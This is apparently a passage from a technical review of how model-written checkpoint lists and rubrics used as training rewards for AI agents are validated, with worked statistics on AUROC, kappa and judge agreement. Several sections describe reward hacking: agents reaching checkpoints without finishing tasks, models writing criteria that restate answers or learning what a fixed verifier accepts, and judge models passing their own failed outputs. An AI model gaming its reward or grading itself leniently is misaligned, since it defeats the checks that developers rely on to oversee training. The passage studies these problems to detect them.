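Fixed test sets, such as AndroidWorld's outcome checks or the outside benchmarks that Shao and colleagues used, provide a stable comparison, but they can't detect changes in anything they don't measure. For example, a test that checks only that the message was sent will pass an agent that has stopped confirming recipients. To catch this, the test set also needs pairs of attempts that differ only in whether the agent confirms the recipient.

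## Testing checkpoints against task outcomes

When a task has an outcome check, developers can test a checkpoint list by running the matcher on held-out trajectories and comparing the checkpoint scores with the true outcomes. If the list describes progress on the task, successful attempts should score higher than failed ones. The test needs failures as well as successes, because a list that gave every attempt a full score would look perfect on successes alone.

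### Measuring agreement on eight attempts

The table shows an invented test on the contact task. The matcher uses the usual five checkpoints and accepts them in any order.

| Attempt | Checkpoints reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C: use the Contacts app and save | 5 each | success |
| D: uses the dialler and saves | 3 | success |
| E: saves the wrong number | 5 | failure |
| F: fills in the form but doesn't save | 4 | failure |
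| G: opens the form and stops | 2 | failure |
| H: scrolls until it runs out of steps | 0 | failure |

The simplest comparison treats a full score as a prediction of success. Precision is the share of full-score attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successes that got a full score. Three of the four full-score attempts succeeded, so precision is 3/4. Three of the four successes got a full score, so recall is also 3/4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.75 here.

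Unlike those measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses partial scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success outscores every failure. The four successes and four failures here form 16 pairs. A, B and C each outscore three failures and tie with E, while D outscores only G and H. AUROC is therefore (3 × 3.5 + 2) / 16, or about 0.78.

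Kendall's tau is a rank correlation. Its numerator is the number of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher minus the number in which the failure scores higher, and its denominator adjusts for ties. Here the numerator is 11 − 2 = 9. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 22 have different scores and 16 have different outcomes, so tau-b, the common version, is 9 / √(22 × 16), or 0.48.

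When there are only two possible outcomes, tau mostly repeats the information in AUROC, and its maximum value is lower. In a large test with equal numbers of successes and failures and no tied scores, a perfect ranking gives a tau-b of about 0.71.

### How well MiRA's checkpoints predict success

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on the checkpoints that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for MiRA. They give Gemini the instruction, the first screenshot and two worked examples for each category of website, and they shuffle the examples so that it doesn't copy a fixed pattern of actions. For a task that asks for the grand total of an invoice, Gemini's four checkpoints are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total.

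| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.84 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.46 |

The success rate also rose with each additional checkpoint an attempt reached. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkpoints work better as a measure of progress than as a pass-or-fail test.

The paper reports these ratios without the counts behind them. The smallest counts that fit are 38 successes that reached all four checkpoints (hits), 10 failures that did so (false alarms) and 25 successes that didn't (misses). They give a precision of 38/48 = 0.7917, a recall of 38/63 = 0.6032 and an F1 of 76/111 = 0.6847, which match the published figures to four decimal places. Doubling or tripling all three counts would fit equally well. If the smallest counts are the actual ones, precision and recall each have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

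By any of these counts, two in five successful runs skipped at least one checkpoint. Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to valid alternative routes, and a sample trajectory in their paper shows how this can happen. The task is to like everything a certain user has posted in a forum. The first two checkpoints are opening the forum and searching for the user's posts. The agent instead opens the list of submissions on the user's profile and upvotes from there, so it could complete the task without reaching either checkpoint.

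Gemini's errors as a matcher would also produce misses, and human labels could separate these from misses caused by the checkpoint list. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) provides such labels for 305 desktop tasks, each divided into an average of 9.2 checkpoints. Annotators recorded whether the agent had completed each checkpoint, made some progress on it or never attempted it. Developers could compute recall from the human labels and again from the matcher's verdicts. Misses that appear only with the matcher's verdicts would suggest matcher errors rather than problems with the list.

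A false alarm may occur because the list omits a requirement, the matcher gives credit too easily, the agent reaches the right state and then leaves it, or the outcome check is wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review GPT-5.5's attempts that were marked as failed on the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for MiRA's main results. In four test settings, the automatic check had rejected 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes that the reviewers confirmed, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format.

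If MiRA's validation labels also marked a fifth of true successes as failures, there would be about 16 unrecognised successes alongside the 63 recognised ones, more than the ten false alarms. Correcting the labels could raise precision, but it could also lower recall, because some of the newly recognised successes would have skipped a checkpoint. The rate for MiRA's agent may differ from GPT-5.5's. Gan and colleagues also reviewed only failures, so they didn't measure how often the check passes a bad attempt.

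### Why fresh trajectories would test more

The trajectories in this validation came from an agent that Wang and colleagues had trained with MiRA. MiRA rewards progress through checkpoints of the same kind, so the agent probably follows the lists more closely than an agent trained another way. This would raise recall. Precision could rise or fall, since the agent may also have learned to reach checkpoints without finishing the task.

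Wang and colleagues also used the validation to improve the prompt, measuring the quality of the checkpoints and changing the examples repeatedly until they found the best version. Choosing the best of several prompts on the same data tends to make the final result look better than it is. A stricter test would use new tasks and an agent that had never trained on the checkpoints, such as the WebRL agent they used for comparison.

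Mondal and Wang (2026), in *JHiMA-WebRL*, repeated the analysis on a different system. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the checkpoints from the instruction and the first screenshot, and a second model of the same size carried out the task. The first model was trained on about 76,000 checkpoint lists that GPT-5.2-Codex wrote after reading recorded trajectories. GPT-5.2-Codex then judged which checkpoints the agent completed in four runs of 154 web tasks. AUROC was 0.838 and tau was 0.516, close to MiRA's results.

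This shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to Gemini's lists, but it doesn't test other routes, because the agent's prompt included the checkpoints as a plan to follow. Reinforcement learning on task success barely changed the checkpoints' predictive value, which beforehand was an AUROC of 0.836 and a tau of 0.503.

Both studies pool attempts at different tasks, which can produce a high AUROC by itself. Suppose ten attempts at an easy task all reach four of four checkpoints and eight succeed, while ten attempts at a hard task all reach one of four and two succeed. Every attempt at the same task has the same score, so the scores can't distinguish successes from failures within a task. The pooled AUROC is still 0.80, because the scores separate the easy task from the hard one. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so for that kind of training developers should compute AUROC within each task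 and average the results.

### Finding checkpoints by statistics alone

MileGPO, with which Qian and colleagues find checkpoints without a writer model, does compare attempts within a task. In each group of eight attempts, it scores every intermediate state v that a successful attempt visited:

S(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 × C(v)

Here p is the success rate of the whole group, and p(v) is the success rate among attempts that visit state v. Coverage, m(v), is the share of successful attempts that visit v. C(v) measures how many recorded steps lead into or out of v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has little weight.

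To apply this to the contact task, suppose that four of eight attempts succeed:

- Three succeed through the Contacts app.
- One succeeds through the dialler.
- One completes the form through the Contacts app but leaves without saving.
- One opens the blank form through the Contacts app and gives up.
- Two open the Contacts app, wander into its settings and fail.

The group success rate is 50%. The table leaves out C(v), which can add at most 0.25.

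| State | Attempts that visit it | Successes among them | Gain over 50% | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts app open | 7 | 3 (43%) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Blank form open | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Number typed on the keypad | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Form completed | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The completed form scores highest because both routes pass through it and most attempts that reach it succeed. The keypad ties with the Contacts app because of one attempt. The settings page isn't a candidate because no successful attempt visited it. Two failed attempts did, so MileGPO treats it as a trap.

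The agent gets extra credit for a step that brings it closer to a high-scoring state and loses credit for one that brings it closer to a trap. The reward doesn't penalize moving away from a checkpoint, so it isn't potential-based shaping and the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it.

MileGPO then compares different steps from the same state. In the example, 60% of the attempts that went from the Contacts app to the blank form succeeded, and none of those that went from there to the settings did, so the form has a margin of +0.60. From the home screen, the only attempt that opened the dialler succeeded, compared with three of the seven that opened the Contacts app, so the dialler has a margin of +0.57. The two margins are almost equal, although the dialler's success rate comes from a single attempt.

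MileGPO adjusts the scores using these margins and a measure of whether a step shortens the path to the goal. On ALFWorld, it drops any candidate without evidence of this local progress. On WebShop, it applies looser conditions and halves the score of any candidate that doesn't meet them.

Qian and colleagues removed these parts in turn. The table shows success rates in percent, including those for GraphGPO, which has no checkpoints.

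| Version | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| Discovery with equal weights | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Discovery with reliability weights | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Discovery with equal weights did worst on both benchmarks. Weighting the candidates by their scores helped, but still did slightly worse than GraphGPO on ALFWorld. Only the full method, which also compares steps, beat GraphGPO there. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so the full method's lead over GraphGPO is about four tasks, and weighting alone adds fewer than two. Qian and colleagues averaged three test runs but list only one training seed, so the small standard deviations they report don't include variation between training runs.

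They also examined why weighting helps, using 569 pairs of WebShop steps. The two steps in each pair started from the same state and received equal credit under GraphGPO, but one came from a successful attempt and the other from a failed one. Weighted checkpoints ranked the successful attempt's step higher in 26.5% of pairs, compared with 17.0% for equal weights. But the weights came from the outcomes of the same attempts, so this isn't a held-out test. Scoring the states on half of the attempts and ranking steps from the other half would be more convincing.

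### Rewarding a writer model for valid criteria

A writer model can also learn from the comparison with outcomes. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics questions with a method called RLCER. One model both answers the questions and writes criteria for good reasoning. A separate, fixed model checks whether each answer's reasoning satisfies each criterion.

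For every question, the model produces eight answers. A criterion counts as valid if it meets two conditions:

- The correlation between satisfying the criterion and giving the correct answer is above 0.2 across the eight answers.
- Some answers satisfy the criterion and others don't.

Each answer earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't, plus up to 1 for satisfying valid criteria. The reward for writing criteria is the share that are valid, plus 1 for correct formatting. If five of ten criteria are valid and the formatting is correct, the model earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

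With eight answers, an irrelevant criterion can easily pass the threshold by luck. Suppose four answers are correct, and each of the eight has a 50% chance of satisfying an irrelevant criterion. The criterion counts as valid if more correct answers than incorrect ones satisfy it, which happens 36% of the time. With 64 answers, it would pass the same threshold about 6% of the time. Useful criteria should still pass more often than irrelevant ones, so the reward can teach the model over many questions, but the label on any single criterion is unreliable. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined and the rule can't identify any valid criteria.

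Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with training on correct answers alone, using models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Correct answers only | RLCER |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 42.9 | 45.0 |
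| SuperGPQA, medicine | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 48.8 | 50.3 |

The first three are mathematics competitions and the others test knowledge of various subjects. RLCER gained an average of 1.3 points with the larger model and 0.9 with the smaller one. Across both models, it scored higher in 11 of 14 comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. The gains are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the larger model's scores differ by less than one question.

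In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the reward for satisfying criteria. Accuracy still improved, whereas random rewards produced no gain and led to sudden drops. They present this as evidence that the criteria work without outcome rewards, but the validity rule uses correct answers to select the criteria, so information about outcomes still reaches the model. The experiment shows that the selected criteria are informative, but it doesn't test whether the method would work without an answer key.

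Rewarding the model for valid criteria also raised the average correlation between its criteria and correctness during training, while the correlation stayed flat with only the formatting reward. The validity reward trains the model to raise this correlation, so the higher accuracy with that reward is more useful evidence. The model could also raise the correlation by writing criteria that restate the answer. A criterion such as "finds 149 valid years" would separate correct answers from incorrect ones on the relevant question without describing good reasoning.

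### What a correlation with success leaves out

A checkpoint can be necessary and have no correlation with success. If the agent enters the name in all eight attempts at the contact task but forgets to save in four, entering the name doesn't distinguish successes from failures. RLCER's rule would reject it as a criterion, even though no attempt can succeed without it. Testing against outcomes can also make an unnecessary checkpoint look necessary. In the MileGPO example, every attempt that included typing a number on the keypad succeeded, but so did three attempts that didn't include it.

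A high AUROC may also come mostly from the last checkpoint. Many of MiRA's lists end with a step that nearly restates the goal, such as submitting the post or identifying the total. In the invented test at the start of this section, removing "Save" from the list lowers AUROC from 0.78 to 0.66. Developers should report AUROC with and without the final checkpoint, because the earlier checkpoints provide information that the outcome check doesn't.

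A correlation between reaching a checkpoint and succeeding at the task doesn't show that reaching the checkpoint caused the success. For example, one of the criteria printed in the RLCER paper rewards an answer for a hierarchical layout, such as bullet points. Careful reasoning may tend to produce a tidy layout, but adding bullet points to a careless answer wouldn't correct it.

Qian and colleagues give a longer example from WebShop, in which the agent must buy a green shirt in a youth fit for less than $40. One attempt searches for shirts under $40 and succeeds. Another searches for shirts between $40 and $50 and fails. The weighted checkpoints favour the first search, and the paper describes this as rewarding the action that respected the price limit. But both searches led to the same shirt, which cost $16.99. The full record shows that the agent selected the youth fit before buying only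 in the successful attempt. That missing selection is much more likely than the search to have caused the failure.

Requirements that the outcome check ignores are even harder to validate this way. For example, confirming a recipient's number before sending a message takes an extra step, so agents that do it may run out of steps slightly more often. The correlation between passing this checkpoint and completing the task would then be zero or negative, and a rule like RLCER's would discard the checkpoint. When the outcome check wrongly passes failed attempts, it makes whatever those attempts did look useful.

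### Tests that go further

The most direct way to test whether checkpoints are necessary is to score another agent's successful runs against them. That agent should differ in ways that affect its route, such as using a different model or being able to call functions directly. Developers should calculate recall separately for each checkpoint, since an overall figure doesn't show which one the agent skipped. If the second agent succeeds without opening the Contacts app, and a person confirms the success, opening the app is optional.

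If all n independent successes include a checkpoint, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such successes would skip it. With 60 successes, that limit is 5%. This limit applies only to the kinds of agent tested, so 20 successes from each of three different agents are more informative than 60 from one.

Testing whether a checkpoint affects success requires changing whether attempts reach it. For example, developers can save the state of an emulated phone and start some attempts with the Contacts app open and others with the dialler open. If the success rates are similar, opening the Contacts app rather than the dialler makes little difference. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one with reasonable reliability takes about 95 attempts from each starting point. At the 3.9 minutes per task that Rawles and colleagues measured, these attempts would take about 12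 hours on one emulated phone, or less than half an hour on 32.

Another option is to give the agent the checkpoints and see whether it does better. Sheng and colleagues put RLCER's criteria in the prompt as hints, and accuracy improved. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written guides with useful routes, required fields and points to verify. Across 165 tasks, with up to 25 steps per attempt, the agent solved 20 tasks only with the guides and 14 only without them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

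If developers use a list only for reward, the corresponding experiment is to train one agent with a checkpoint and another without it, then compare their success rates. Repeating this for every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with those that another agent's successes have already given developers reason to doubt.

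## Checking criteria when no outcome label exists

Comparing criteria with outcomes requires knowing which attempts succeeded. Developers often lack that information for research reports and medical answers, and they may use one model to write the criteria, apply them and learn from the scores. The same error can then affect every stage. For example, a model that wrongly treats antibiotics as necessary for every baby with a fever may write that requirement into the rubric, give credit to answers that recommend antibiotics, and learn to recommend them more often. Its score rises, and no step in the process reveals the error.

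An older copy of the same model can catch some of these mistakes cheaply. A judge from another model family is more independent, and people are even more so, but both cost more.

### How EvoRubric screens its own criteria

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on medical, writing and science questions. The model writes eight answers to each question, then reads them and writes four separate sets of criteria meant to capture differences that the existing criteria miss. A frozen copy of the model from before training, called the meta-verifier, screens every criterion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which also stays fixed, scores the answers on the criteria that remain.

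For medical questions, the meta-verifier rejects criteria that contradict medical guidelines, repeat existing criteria, or are impossible to check. It also rejects criteria that reward length or generic advice such as "consult a doctor", or that make irrelevant formatting demands.

The model's reward for a set of criteria is:

reward = v × (1 + d + c) − penalties

Here v is the share of proposed criteria that the meta-verifier accepts, and d is the share of accepted criteria on which the eight answers get different scores. The last term, c, is the correlation between the scores from this set and the average scores from the other sets, with negative values set to zero. The penalties discourage long or lopsided sets. If the meta-verifier accepts four of five criteria, the eight answers get different scores on three of those four, and the correlation is 0.5, then the reward before penalties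 is 0.8 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) = 1.8.

The training program stores up to ten criteria per question. It adds criteria only from the set that agrees most with the others, and only if that set's correlation is above 0.2. A separate group of base criteria never changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to neither the agent's nor the grader's model family, judged the final answers on five benchmarks. With EvoRubric, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3 over three training runs, compared with 53.2 when a frozen model of the same size wrote the evolving criteria and 52.9 with static criteria. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1 with EvoRubric and 59.1 with each alternative. The table shows the smaller model's results on two medical benchmarks when Guan and colleagues removed parts of the method.

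| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| No meta-verifier | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| No agreement between sets | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| No stored criteria | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| No reward for writing criteria | 41.6 | 49.9 |

The medical training questions came from HealthBench. Trained without the meta-verifier, the model still gained nearly nine points on other HealthBench questions, but it did worse than before training on LLMEval-Med, a separate Chinese benchmark. Testing only on HealthBench would not have revealed this decline.

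Three annotators examined the stored criteria for 20 medical questions after each pass through the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows the share they considered invalid.

| Pass | With meta-verifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 39.1% |

The meta-verifier filtered out many bad criteria, although more than a fifth of its decisions differed from the annotators'. Invalid criteria still became more common, rising from 2 of 185 to 8 of 157. Those counts are small, but the larger model showed a similar rise. One possible reason is that the model is rewarded for every criterion the meta-verifier accepts and, because the meta-verifier is fixed, gradually learns what it accepts.

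### When copies agree on a mistake

The run without the meta-verifier also tests agreement as a safeguard, because criteria still had to come from whichever of the four sets agreed most with the others. By the end, 75 of the 192 stored criteria were invalid, and 30 of those conflicted with medical facts. The same model produces all four sets from the same answers, so they can easily share a mistake. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

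Agreement can even penalise the correct set of criteria. In the contact task, suppose attempts A and B succeed through the Contacts app, C succeeds through the dialler, and D fails. Three sets of criteria wrongly require the Contacts app. The fourth correctly accepts either route, so it disagrees with the other three about C.

| Set | A | B | C | D | Correlation with the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
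| Each of the three that require the Contacts app | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| The one that accepts either route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |

The correct set gets a lower reward, and its criteria never enter the store. The meta-verifier might not help, because "Open the Contacts app" is measurable and doesn't contradict any facts.

In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers overall on 21 questions and those from the model trained with the frozen criteria writer on 14. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise on 27 questions and less concise on 5. On factual correctness, the split was 20 to 19. The reward for writing criteria doesn't include a check against any outside source, so it isn't surprising that the answers improved more in conciseness than in factual correctness.

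### DRACO with the agent as its own judge

In one DRACO run, Gandhi and colleagues used the agent's own model, Qwen3.6-27B, instead of GPT-5.4 to write and apply the criteria. To make its judgments stricter, they let it reason before answering and had it score each attempt three times, counting a criterion as met only if it passed every time. Judging cost $316 instead of $1,607.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is the banking part of τ-bench, on which the agent never trained.

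| Source of reward | AppWorld, ordinary set | AppWorld, harder set | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Outcome check | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| The agent's own model | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

On AppWorld's ordinary tasks, the agent trained with GPT-5.4 led the self-judged agent by about seven tasks. It was also more consistent, solving 72.8% of them in all three test runs, compared with 65.5% for the self-judged agent. On τ-bench, the self-judged agent led by less than one task out of 97 and was more consistent, solving 11.7% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 8.6%.

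Some of the improvement would have occurred without useful judging. When Gandhi and colleagues trained the agent on random rewards, it reached 74.0% on the ordinary set, 4.6 points above the untrained model. With self-judging, it scored about seven points higher than that, so the verdicts were clearly informative. But AppWorld suits self-judging because the agent writes code and the record shows what each call returned, while a medical answer contains much less evidence of its mistakes.

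Gandhi and colleagues also had the agent's model re-judge criteria that GPT-5.4 had already judged, giving a single verdict without reasoning. The two models agreed on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. Most disagreements were lenient. The agent's model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. Its rate of lenient errors rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. The agent had no incentive to exploit this leniency because GPT-5.4 provided the rewards in this run, but it would have one if its own model were the judge.

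Gandhi and colleagues argue that lenient errors do limited harm because they narrow the differences between attempts without reversing their order. They are mostly right. Suppose attempt A fails one of four criteria, attempt B fails two, and the judge misses each failure independently with probability 0.304. The two attempts then tie about 32% of the time, which wastes training data. B outranks A about 6% of the time, which is more harmful because the model is then trained to favor the worse attempt.

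The agent's model was worse at writing criteria than at applying them. It reproduced 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria, whereas GPT-5.4 reproduced 43% of its own when it read a different attempt at the same task. When merging proposals, the agent's model kept 15.3 criteria per group, while GPT-5.4 kept 6.3, and every attempt passed many of the extra criteria. Merging takes only one call per group, so a developer with a small budget could start by using a stronger outside model for that step.

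Better agreement with GPT-5.4 would not prove that either model was right. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the judge in this kind of training defines the objective rather than just estimating it. If GPT-5.4 consistently gives credit for a pointless step, the agent learns to perform that step and the pass rate rises.

### How much judges favour their own answers

A judge's leniency towards its own work would matter less if it were equally lenient towards everyone's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. For every answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that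 wrote it, so an answer does not score higher on this measure just for being strong.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined pass-or-fail criteria that a program can verify, such as "use no commas" or a unit test for code. They measured how often a judge model wrongly passed its own failed outputs and divided that by how often it wrongly passed failed outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

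On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its high ratio reflects a small number of errors. Its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of similar difficulty, which suggests that harder-to-spot failures were not the only reason it was high. Some judges showed no bias on these tests. On the simpler instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and for most judges the difference could have been due to chance.

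HealthBench has no answers that a program can check, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five others or of a panel that included it. GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave its own nearly 11. The two Llama models judged their own failures more strictly than other models' failures. Self-preference was more likely on criteria that penalise a fault than on those that reward a strength. This complicates rubric revision, because Tian and colleagues found that criteria targeting flaws worked best in training.

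In GRPO, a bonus that the judge gives equally to all of an agent's attempts cancels out, so the harm comes from failures that the judge overlooks in some attempts but not others. Self-preference also distorts comparisons between agents from different families, such as when a developer decides which one to release. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't test this in training.

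They also found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as each judge alone. Criteria on which judges often disagreed were more prone to this bias, and dropping them helped.

### Measuring agreement between judges

Raw agreement can look impressive when most verdicts are passes. If two judges each pass 90% of attempts at random, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

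κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. For graded scales, a weighted version of kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that calculates kappa for each criterion. The software also asks the judge about one criterion at a time, requires a short explanation, and lets the judge answer that it can't assess the criterion.

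In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored research reports from three systems on 931 expert-written criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53 (moderate agreement). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge.

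On 80 chatbot conversations with reference labels, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Combining three or five verdicts from the same model raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of all three models scored 57.1%, below Gemini alone. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup only once, but the results suggest that adding a weak judge for variety can lower accuracy.

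They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini as the judge. Its average score rose by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5.4-mini scored new answers from the same two versions of the model, the gain was 0.023, which could have been due to chance. The new answers, and not only the change of judge, may explain the difference between the two gains.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that people review cases with low agreement, but caution that consistency can't show whether criteria measure the right thing. For example, two judges could agree perfectly on whether an agent opened the Contacts app even if the task doesn't require opening it.

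### What ADMIRE's raters judged

People can recognise an unnecessary requirement if asked to look for one. Zheng and colleagues asked experts whether the elements in each of ADMIRE's final lists existed, whether an agent could carry out the steps in that order, and whether the level of detail was right. The experts gave the lists an average of 4.42 out of 5, but they had not been asked to look for unnecessary requirements. Fewer than 5% of the lists contained invented interface elements, mostly where the instruction was ambiguous.

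The list for the contact task would score well on all three questions, although it excludes the dialler. The ratings therefore show that the final lists were plausible, but they do not show whether bad versions misdirected the agent earlier in training.

Guan and colleagues' audit was better suited to detecting drift because the annotators checked the same 20 questions four times and recorded the type of each error. A single check at the end would have found about 95% of the criteria valid and not shown that the share was falling. But the annotators checked only what was in the store, so they couldn't detect requirements that had been dropped.

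### A review routine

The following routine combines these checks. No study has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are starting points.

1. **Before training**, have people who know the task write down the steps that no revision may remove, such as confirming a recipient. Have two judges from different model families score about 100 attempts, and rewrite any criterion with a kappa below 0.4.
2. **At every revision**, have a program compare the old and new versions and flag deleted or merged criteria. A person should read the flagged changes before they affect the reward.
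3. **At four or more points during training**, have two people review the criteria for the same 20 tasks, plus a few new ones. Show them the previous version and several attempts, including one that took an unusual route. For each criterion, they should ask whether a good attempt could fail it, and then whether a bad attempt could pass everything.
4. **At the same points**, take 200 verdicts in which an outside judge failed the agent, and count how many of them the training judge passed. People should check some of these disagreements, because the outside judge can be wrong too.

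| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A protected step is missing | Restore the previous version immediately |
| Reviewers find at least four invalid criteria in 100 | Restore the last version that passed review |
| The training judge's rate of lenient errors rises by ten points | Pause training and replace or recalibrate the judge |
| Judges or reviewers can't agree on a criterion | Remove it from the reward until someone rewrites it |

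If 1% of criteria are invalid, a sample of 100 will contain four or more invalid criteria about 2% of the time, so false alarms should be rare. If 5% are invalid, this will happen about 74% of the time. A rise in lenient errors as large as the one in DRACO would trigger the third response in roughly three out of four checks.

Restoring old criteria doesn't undo what the agent learned from the bad ones, so developers should save a copy of the agent with each approved version of the criteria. After a rollback, they can have the outside judge score the current agent and the saved copy on the restored criteria, and resume from the saved copy if the current agent does worse.

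## Comparing model-written checkpoints with hand-written ones

Zheng and colleagues trained agents with hand-written checkpoint lists and with GPT-4o's lists to compare the two. Human annotators wrote lists for ADMIRE's training tasks, and these stayed fixed. GPT-4o revised its own lists throughout training, as it normally does in ADMIRE. For the 3-billion-parameter (3B) agent, the researchers also tried GPT-4o's final lists from the 7B agent's training, without further revision. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

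| Checkpoint lists | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 28.4 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| From the 7B agent's training, fixed | 27.6 | – | 54.4 | – |
| Model-written, revised | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

On AndroidWorld, both agents scored 2.6 points higher with the revised lists than with the human-written ones. On MobileMiniWob++, the 7B agent did better with the human-written lists, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the revised lists are better in every setting.

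### A gap of three tasks

The lead of 2.6 points is three of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The 7B agent solved 51 with revised lists and 48 with human ones. The standard error of the higher score is:

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 116) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

The other score has nearly the same standard error. If the two were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, more than twice the gap.

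Both agents attempted the same tasks, so counting wins and losses, as SAGE does, is a fairer test. The best case for the revised lists is three wins and no losses. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, 25% of the time.

The equal lead with the 3B agent mildly supports revised lists. But over the 208 tasks in the two benchmarks combined, the 7B agent solved only about one more with revised lists than with human ones. Zheng and colleagues mark ADMIRE's scores as statistically significant in their main comparison of rewards, but they report no significance test for revised lists against human ones.

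### Who wrote the list and whether it changed

Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because the human lists differed from GPT-4o's in both who wrote them and whether they were revised. The table shows the 7B agent's AndroidWorld results by author and treatment.

| Author | Fixed | Revised during training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 44.0% |

The comparison lacks human-written lists that people revise on the same schedule as GPT-4o, so the lead could come from better writing, revision, or both.

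The 3B agent used fixed lists from both sources, and it solved 33 tasks with the human lists and 32 with GPT-4o's. This is a rough comparison because GPT-4o had already revised its lists for a different agent, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o writes better lists than people do. If the three-task lead is real, revision is the more likely cause.

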